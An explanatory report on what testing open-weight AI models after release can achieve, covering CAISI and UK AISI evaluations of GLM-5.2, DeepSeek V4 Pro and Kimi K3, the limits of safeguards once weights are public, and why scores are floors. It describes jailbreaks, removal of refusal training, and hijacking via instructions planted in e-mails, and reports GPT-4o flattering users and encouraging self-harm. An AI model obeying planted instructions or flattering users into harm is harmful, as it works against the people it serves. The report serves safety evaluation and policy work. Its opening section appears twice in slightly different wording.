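# What testing open-weight AI models after release can still accomplish

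## What can no longer be undone once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is essentially a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights using vast amounts of text until the model can predict and then generate language. The weights store much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

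American laboratories generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers. People use these closed models through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests) without getting a copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models instead post the weights on a public model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Releasing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source, because the developer may keep the training data and training code private. Meta made open-weight releases popular with its Llama models in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to them with R1 in early 2025. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight models too.

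Public weights have advantages for adopters, meaning the companies, agencies and people who build on or use a released model. Adopters can keep their data on their own machines. No provider can change or discontinue the model they use, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Adopters can also adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as texts in a language that the original developer neglected. They can then publish the adapted model, called a derivative.

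The same permanence means nobody can take a dangerous model back. Governments and private groups still test open-weight models after release, so it is fair to ask what the results are for.

### The controls that end with publication

Developers protect a model with two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights and mainly make the model refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards run on the host's computers and consist of filters on questions and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans. A download includes only the model-level safeguards, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training, often easily, as UK AISI warned.

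In June 2026 Anthropic used most of the controls that a closed developer has. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. The US government learned of one such technique from a report by Amazon researchers, and three days after the release it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government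 lifted the order 18 days after the shutdown, and customers had the model back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic thought the recall was unjustified because the technique was narrow and other public models could do the same work. In Anthropic's own comparison, Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download, produced the same demonstration of an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) as Fable 5. The order therefore cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 without affecting any copy of Kimi K2.7.

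Publication affects some of these controls more than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone running a private copy can leave out the filters, because they are separate programs. The developer can no longer monitor that person's prompts, because they don't pass through its servers. It also can't ban the person by closing an account, because running a downloaded model doesn't require one.

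A developer can still publish a corrected version of a released model, but the correction works only where downstream users choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, stresses this limit. Someone misusing the old version has no reason to update. Withdrawing the model does even less, because taking the files down makes them harder to find but leaves the copies already made in use.

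In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two. Testing after release is ordinary for closed models too, but their developers can do more with the results.

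Companies can still restrict people who use an open-weight model through a hosted service. Moonshot and Z.ai offer their models through their own services, where they can filter and ban like any closed developer, and outside hosts can do the same on theirs. The largest models need so much computing power and expertise that Tse and colleagues think the risk of deliberate repurposing comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

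## What can no longer be undone once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that make up a language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi. During training, an algorithm adjusts them using vast amounts of text until the model can predict and then generate language, and they hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

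American laboratories generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers. People use these closed models through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model) and never receive a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights on a public site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face. Releasing the weights does not make a model fully open source, because the developer may keep the training data and training code private. Meta helped to popularise open-weight releases with its Llama models in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to them with R1 in early 2025. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight model families too.

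Adopters, meaning the companies, agencies and people who build on or use a released model, benefit from this. They can keep their data on their own machines. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that no provider can change or discontinue the model they use. Adopters can also adapt the model, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as texts in a language the original developer neglected. They can then publish the resulting model, called a derivative.

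The same permanence means that nobody can take back a dangerous model. Governments and private groups still test open-weight models after release, which raises the question of what the results are for.

### The controls that end with publication

Developers protect a model with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights and mainly make the model refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards run outside the model on the host's computers and consist of filters on questions and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans. A download includes only the model-level safeguards, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training, often easily, as UK AISI warned.

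In June 2026 Anthropic used most of the controls that a closed developer has. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government, which had learned of one such technique from a report by Amazon researchers, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).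 The government lifted the order 18 days after the shutdown, and access was due to return the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic thought the recall was unjustified because the technique was narrow and other public models could do the same work. In Anthropic's comparison, Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download, produced the same demonstration of an exploit (a working attack that takes advantage of a software flaw) as Fable 5. The order removed every customer's access to Fable 5 but did not affect any copies of Kimi K2.7.

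A developer loses some controls entirely when it publishes a model's weights. Filters are separate programs, and someone who runs a private copy can leave them out, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The developer can't monitor that copy because the prompts don't pass through its servers. It also can't ban the user by closing an account, because running a downloaded model doesn't require one.

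The developer can still publish a corrected version of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, stresses that the correction works only where downstream users choose to install it. Someone who is misusing the old version has no reason to update. Withdrawing the model is even less effective, because taking the files down makes them harder to find but leaves existing copies in use.

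In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues made the comparison. Testing after release is ordinary practice for closed models, but the developer of an open-weight model can do far less about any problems found.

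Companies can still restrict some users of open-weight models. Moonshot and Z.ai also offer their models through their own services, where they can filter content and ban users as closed developers do, and outside hosts can do the same on theirs. The largest models need so much computing power and expertise that Tse and colleagues think the risk of malicious repurposing lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they add that a single capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

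A model's dangers may also become apparent only after its release. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the US government in April 2024 that nobody can recall the weights if new techniques later unlock a worrying capability. He added that further training can make a model more capable than it was at release (*Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, 2024). The NTIA, the agency that had asked for comments, concluded that year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

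### Evaluation as a release gate

Much of the thinking behind today's safety tests assumed that someone could still decide not to train or deploy a model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, set out this approach. Developers would test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with weapons, and for the tendency to use them harmfully. The developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors would all supply results. These would go into a risk assessment, which would inform, or even bind, decisions about whether to train the model, whether to deploy it and how tightly to secure it.

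They imagined exposure growing in steps as evidence of safety accumulated. The developer would keep testing after launch and could "adjust or terminate the deployment" at any time. Every step depends on the developer controlling access, so that if a worrying result appears in the fourth month, the developer can narrow access or close the service.

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can test it privately, let selected partners examine it and still decide to withhold the weights. Once the weights are public, test results can no longer inform that decision. A government body that examines a foreign model is usually worse placed, since it may see the weights only when everyone else does. The US government has a voluntary review of models before release, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones, an exclusion MacCarthy (2026) criticized in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should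 Apply to Open Weight Models*.

Two parts of the 2023 proposal do not depend on the power to stop a release. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted results to keep policymakers and other outsiders informed, and they expected problems found in one deployed model to inform the training of the next. These were supplements to the power to stop a release, but they are most of what is left once a model is on thousands of private machines.

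### Who tests after release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body within the standards agency NIST, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as any member of the public could, and ran them on its own cloud servers. UK AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023 and compares open-weight models with closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute is the government counterpart to these two bodies, and Epoch AI is a research group that follows trends in AI capabilities.

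Private companies also test released models. Graphistry and Semgrep ran security evaluations of GLM-5.2 soon after its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Rival laboratories test such models when they need a comparison, as Anthropic did with Kimi K2.7.

### The decisions that remain open

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that the first step in designing a safety evaluation is to identify the decision it will serve. Its worked example is an official deciding whether to allow an AI system's deployment, a decision that no longer exists once the weights are public. The principle still applies after release. A test result, such as a finding that a model can write exploits, is useful only if it can change what someone decides to do.

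Several groups of people still have such decisions to make.

- Adopters choose which model to use and what protections to put around it. A company that learns that a model tends to obey instructions hidden in e-mails can keep it away from the company's mail, or pick another model.

- Governments and large firms write purchasing rules. A rule can keep a model out of a ministry or off a contractor's machines. It does nothing about an attacker, who does not buy through the procurement office.

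- Hosting sites and cloud providers decide which models to carry, and the law can reach them. How much this achieves is in dispute. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so that a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy answers that most people would still need a platform to download from or a cloud company's servers to run on, and that a ban would make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary businesses. Both can be right, since they have different users in mind. Khawam (2026) takes a middle view in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*: developers lose control on publication, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

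- Defenders can prepare for what a model makes possible. They can repair software, watch networks more closely or, against biological misuse, have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. None of this requires control over the model. That makes it especially valuable here, because prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Defenders may even get a head start from the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

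- Closed developers decide how strictly to guard their own models, and what anyone can already download bears on that choice. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Experts had broadly agreed to judge open-weight releases by it by January 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Anthropic's complaint about the Fable 5 order applied the same reasoning to a closed model.

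- Developers of open-weight models have not yet published their next one. They can delay it, test it harder, release it in stages or keep its weights private. Tse and colleagues advise them to look back over successive releases when they decide, because small increases in risk can add up even where each release looked acceptable by itself.

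## How is a downloaded model tested, and what have the tests found?

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, finished on July 8, 2026, is a good example of how a government body tests a model it has downloaded. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on June 13 and published the weights on June 16, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The model has 753 billion weights, which take up 1.51 terabytes.

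### From download to results

CAISI ran its copy of the weights on cloud servers with Nvidia's data-centre chips. It sent no prompts to Z.ai's API or to the outside companies that host the model. CAISI warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on safeguards and security.

CAISI then had to choose a numerical precision. The full version of GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits of memory for each weight. A compressed version, FP8, uses 8 bits, but the rounding can make a model slightly worse. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings, such as those for how much text the model can take in and how random its answers are, and let the model reason for as long as it could.

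A mistake at this stage can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI therefore reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It reproduced Z.ai's results on both, which suggested that the set-up was sound and that the rounding did little harm. Both tests consist of short questions, though, so they might not reveal a fault that appears only when the model works through hundreds of steps. Even small choices can affect scores. On the other mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a Z.ai prompt containing instructions for laying out its answer.

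The capability tests came next. Some are exams with right and wrong answers. In others the model works as an agent, repeatedly choosing a command for a program to run and seeing the result before choosing the next. CAISI gives every model the same program and the same budget, which on two of the tests is one million "weighted tokens". Each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes counts in full, while the text it reads counts for much less. CAISI tested the closed models without their system-level safeguards, so that filters would not hide what the models could do. All the models, open and closed, kept their refusal training.

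For the safeguard tests, CAISI tested most of the closed models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 with no filters, as someone running a private copy would have it. It gave each model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal training). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak. But when CAISI had it build exploits as an agent, in ten tasks with no overtly malicious framing, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

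The security tests measure whether outsiders can make a model act against its user. CAISI had each model work as an office assistant and planted hostile instructions in the e-mails, calendar entries and documents the model read. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested.

### Putting different tests on one scale

In 2025, CAISI measured hacking skill with two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), CVE-Bench and Cybench. By mid-2026 it had moved to harder ones, so a score of 40% on an old benchmark doesn't indicate the same skill as 40% on a new one. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method from the study of human exams.

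Imagine that hundreds of students sit several different papers, and that enough of them sit more than one for the papers to overlap. A question that even strong students get wrong is probably hard, and a student who gets hard questions right is probably strong. Item response theory estimates the strength of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

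pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI used results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks for the overall scale in the GLM-5.2 report, and it fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks.

CAISI converts the abilities into points, much like chess ratings. A model with 400 points more than another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% success rate means odds of 1. From there, an extra 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which raises the success rate to 3.16 / 4.16, or about 76%. An extra 400 points raises the odds to 10 and the success rate to 10 / 11, or about 91%.

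The same gain in points raises a model's success rate less when that rate starts near zero. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, one with 400 more points solves it about 9% of the time. On the hardest cyber tasks, a large gain in points may therefore still leave a model failing most of the time.

The formula gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling overall score. Individual benchmark scores are therefore still worth reading.

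### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%, and GPT-5 scored 65.6%.

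OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 49.5% on Cybench and 42.2% on CVE-Bench. Its average across the two was level with that of Kimi K2 Thinking, so the new Chinese model did not greatly increase the hacking skill that anyone could download. Kimi K2 Thinking was further ahead of gpt-oss in fixing software bugs (56.2% against 42.6%) and in competition mathematics, where it scored 93.1% on one test, slightly higher than GPT-5.

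The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026), published on May 1, used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to the list beforehand, so it could not pick the benchmarks on which the model did badly. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning.

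DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91%, but the gap was wider on PortBench (44% to 60%) and ARC-AGI-2 (46% to 63%).

One possible reason is that V4 Pro had seen public test questions, or very similar ones, in training. But it also trailed Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking puzzles that CAISI describes as public. V4 Pro scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the puzzles, and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, so familiar questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek may have reported the kinds of test its model does well on.

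V4 Pro scored 800 on the points scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in the comparison, scored 1260. By the 400-point rule, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 solves it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The American model closest to V4 Pro in score was the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini, with 749. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs.

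### GLM-5.2

CAISI's July assessment added ExploitBench, a cyber test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 "flags" to capture. The easiest involve reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Harder ones involve reading and changing the program's memory at will, and the most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run whatever code they like. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures.

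These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are from Anthropic. The company at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders because the model is skilled at building exploits.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
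| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 scores about as well as the closed models in mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, but much lower on agentic tasks. It captured a little over half as many ExploitBench flags as Opus 4.8, and on PortBench it did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

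CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Z.ai had placed its model's coding skill between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had published no results for cyber capabilities, safeguards or hijacking, so outside testing could provide new public information on those subjects.

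UK AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking skill separately and reached a similar conclusion. Its 70 short tasks ranged from some that a data analyst with little security knowledge might manage to eight that require an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. When it gave the models 20 times as many tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2's closest matches among the closed models stayed the same. The two institutes used different tasks and found the same closed model to be the nearest equal, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

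UK AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a whole attack. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

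An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, $85 with either Opus model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. The price of one Opus attempt would cover about 70 with V4 Pro, although many attempts by a weak model don't necessarily achieve as much as one by a strong model.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together, using ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

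On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The technology news site The Decoder took the last figure from the institutes' chart. If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, Kimi K3 captured about five per flaw and the leading models about twelve. Kimi K3 got part of the way to a serious exploit but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average.

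Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

That one success pulls the average up. If the average was exactly 17, the other nine attempts ended at about step 15. One success in ten attempts is also too little evidence to estimate the model's success rate precisely, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The two best closed models completed the range in six and seven of their ten attempts. The later steps are also longer and more specialised, as the trade publication TechInformed explains, so the step count overstates how much of the work a model has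 done, and a model that stops at step 17 has done less than half.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found Kimi K3 stronger than GLM-5.2. In one set of challenges, GLM-5.2 had often navigated a target or begun an attack but had solved nothing, and Kimi K3 got further. In a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes. These findings fit the government results well. Kimi K3 was better than earlier open-weight models at sustaining a long attack, but still weak at the hardest technical steps.

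The institutes placed Kimi K3 on the points scale for cyber skill using only its ExploitBench results. Item response theory allows this because the difficulty of ExploitBench's 41 tasks had already been estimated from other models' results. But the tasks are few and all involve building exploits, so the institutes gave Kimi K3's score a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 assessment and 24% in the joint report two weeks later (24.4%, according to The Decoder). The reports do not explain the change. Chance probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because CAISI put the standard error of its first figure, a measure of random variation, at only 0.9 points. For the July 8 assessment, CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench, the 8-bit weights and a limit of 300 messages per task. The joint report does not give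 the settings behind its figure, so one of them may have changed. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on either figure, but it is safer to compare models within one report than across two.

### How long the reports took

A result's usefulness depends partly on when it arrives. The table shows the number of days from each model's announcement, and from the publication of its weights, to the government report.

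| Model | Announced | Weights published | Report published | Days from announcement | Days from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 6, 2025 | Nov 6, 2025 | Dec 12, 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 at most | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 13, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 34 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 | 4 days before |
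| GLM-5.3 (US report) | Aug 14, 2026 | about Aug 28, 2026 (planned) | Sept 17, 2026 | 34 | about 20 |
| GLM-5.3 (Japanese report) | Aug 14, 2026 | about Aug 28, 2026 (planned) | Oct 30, 2026 | 77 | about 63 |

CAISI does not give a release day for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the table assumes April, when CAISI tested it. The date for GLM-5.3's weights is also approximate. Z.ai announced that model on August 14 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it worked on safety (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI published its report on September 17 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026), and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on October 30 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

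Testing accounts for only part of the delay. CAISI (2026) completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, but did not release it until July 17. The document is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI was still editing it on the day it came out. During those nine days, people could download the model but not read the finished results.

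The Kimi K3 report was much faster but also much narrower. It has two cyber tests and a short comment that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, while the GLM-5.2 assessment covers nine capability benchmarks and separate tests of safeguards and hijacking. The Kimi K3 report was technically a pre-release evaluation, because Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. Moonshot published them four days later, on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

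According to a Chinese account, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), the Center for a New American Security has proposed that the US Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, publish a national-security risk assessment within 72 hours of every major release. Even the Kimi K3 report came a week after the announcement. To meet a 72-hour limit, CAISI would probably need access before the release, or would have to start with a few quick tests and publish the rest later.

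### What testers gain by running the model themselves

Testing a model before its weights are released can limit which tests are possible. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so they couldn't download the model and run it on a setup of their choice. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were out.

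A tester with the weights has a copy that stays the same. A developer can change a closed model, or the filters around it, without telling anyone, so a tester who gets a new result in August may not know whether the model has changed since July. If both reports of GLM-5.2's ExploitBench scores used the same published files, the difference between the scores must come from how the testers ran the model or from chance.

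The tester doesn't need the developer's permission either. To measure what the closed models could do, CAISI needed versions without system-level safeguards, which the public can't get. With GLM-5.2, it just didn't add filters. The tests also stayed private because Z.ai couldn't see the prompts. PortBench is useful partly because its tasks are secret, and sending secret tasks through a developer's API reveals them to the developer.

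Other people can repeat the tests on the same weights years later, even after the developer has withdrawn the model. But they need enough hardware to run the model. At the same precision, Kimi K3 takes nearly four times as much memory as GLM-5.2, so in practice only well-funded groups can check a government's results on the largest models.

The weights also let a tester record the calculations that lead to an answer, train the model further to see what it could become, or remove its refusal training, as a determined attacker would. Through an API, a tester generally sees only the answers. Some of the research by UK AISI's Model Transparency team depends on access to weights. CAISI had the same access to GLM-5.2 but left the refusal training in place for all its published tests.

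## How far can the results be trusted?

If GLM-5.2 solves a hacking puzzle for CAISI, that proves the model can solve it. A failure proves much less, because anyone with the weights can give the model more time, run it with a different program or retrain it, and it may then succeed. A score on a test of dangerous capabilities is therefore a minimum, and the model may be able to do much more.

Closed models have the same problem in a milder form. Their customers can also add tools and try again, but can train the model further only if the developer lets them.

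### Why a score is a floor

Someone with a private copy of a model can get a higher score than a tester did by training it further on chosen tasks, connecting it to software that makes up for its weaknesses, or combining it with other models, perhaps by having a stronger one write the plan. Japan's AI Safety Institute warned when it gave its own results that not finding a capability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it, 日本時事新聞 reported.

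Z.ai showed how much a model can gain from further training. A language model's first and largest stage of training produces a "base model", which the developer then improves in a stage called post-training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, according to Z.ai's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for the V8 browser engine, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, another exploit-building test, it solved 105 of 869 tasks with two hours for each, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

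The two announcements came two months apart, and by August it was clear that the July results for GLM-5.2 had not shown the limit of what its base model could support. Few outside groups have Z.ai's staff, data and computers, so most could not have made the same improvement. But a group that tried would not have needed to train a new base model, the most expensive part.

Z.ai calls the new hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reported that Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A group that wanted a better hacking model could do the same.

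The government testers did not try every way of getting more out of the models. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only what people can achieve through prompts. UK AISI did no special elicitation (work to bring out the most a model can do) and thought its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly. "Slightly" may be right for the models as published, but it is harder to defend for what they could do after more training.

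Time limits also hold scores down. When Z.ai raised the limit for each ExploitGym task from two hours to six, GLM-5.3's total rose from 105 to 130 and Kimi K3's rose from 36 to 70. Z.ai based the time limits on each model's typical speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so two hours allowed GLM-5.3 up to 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 up to 288,000. Part of GLM-5.3's lead therefore reflects its speed, which matters less to an attacker who can leave a model running for a week.

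### Training the model towards the danger

An evaluator can get closer to measuring the limit of what a model can do by acting as a determined attacker would. In worst-case testing, the evaluator trains the model to be more dangerous and then measures the result. The first large example was OpenAI's August 2025 study of its own gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues.

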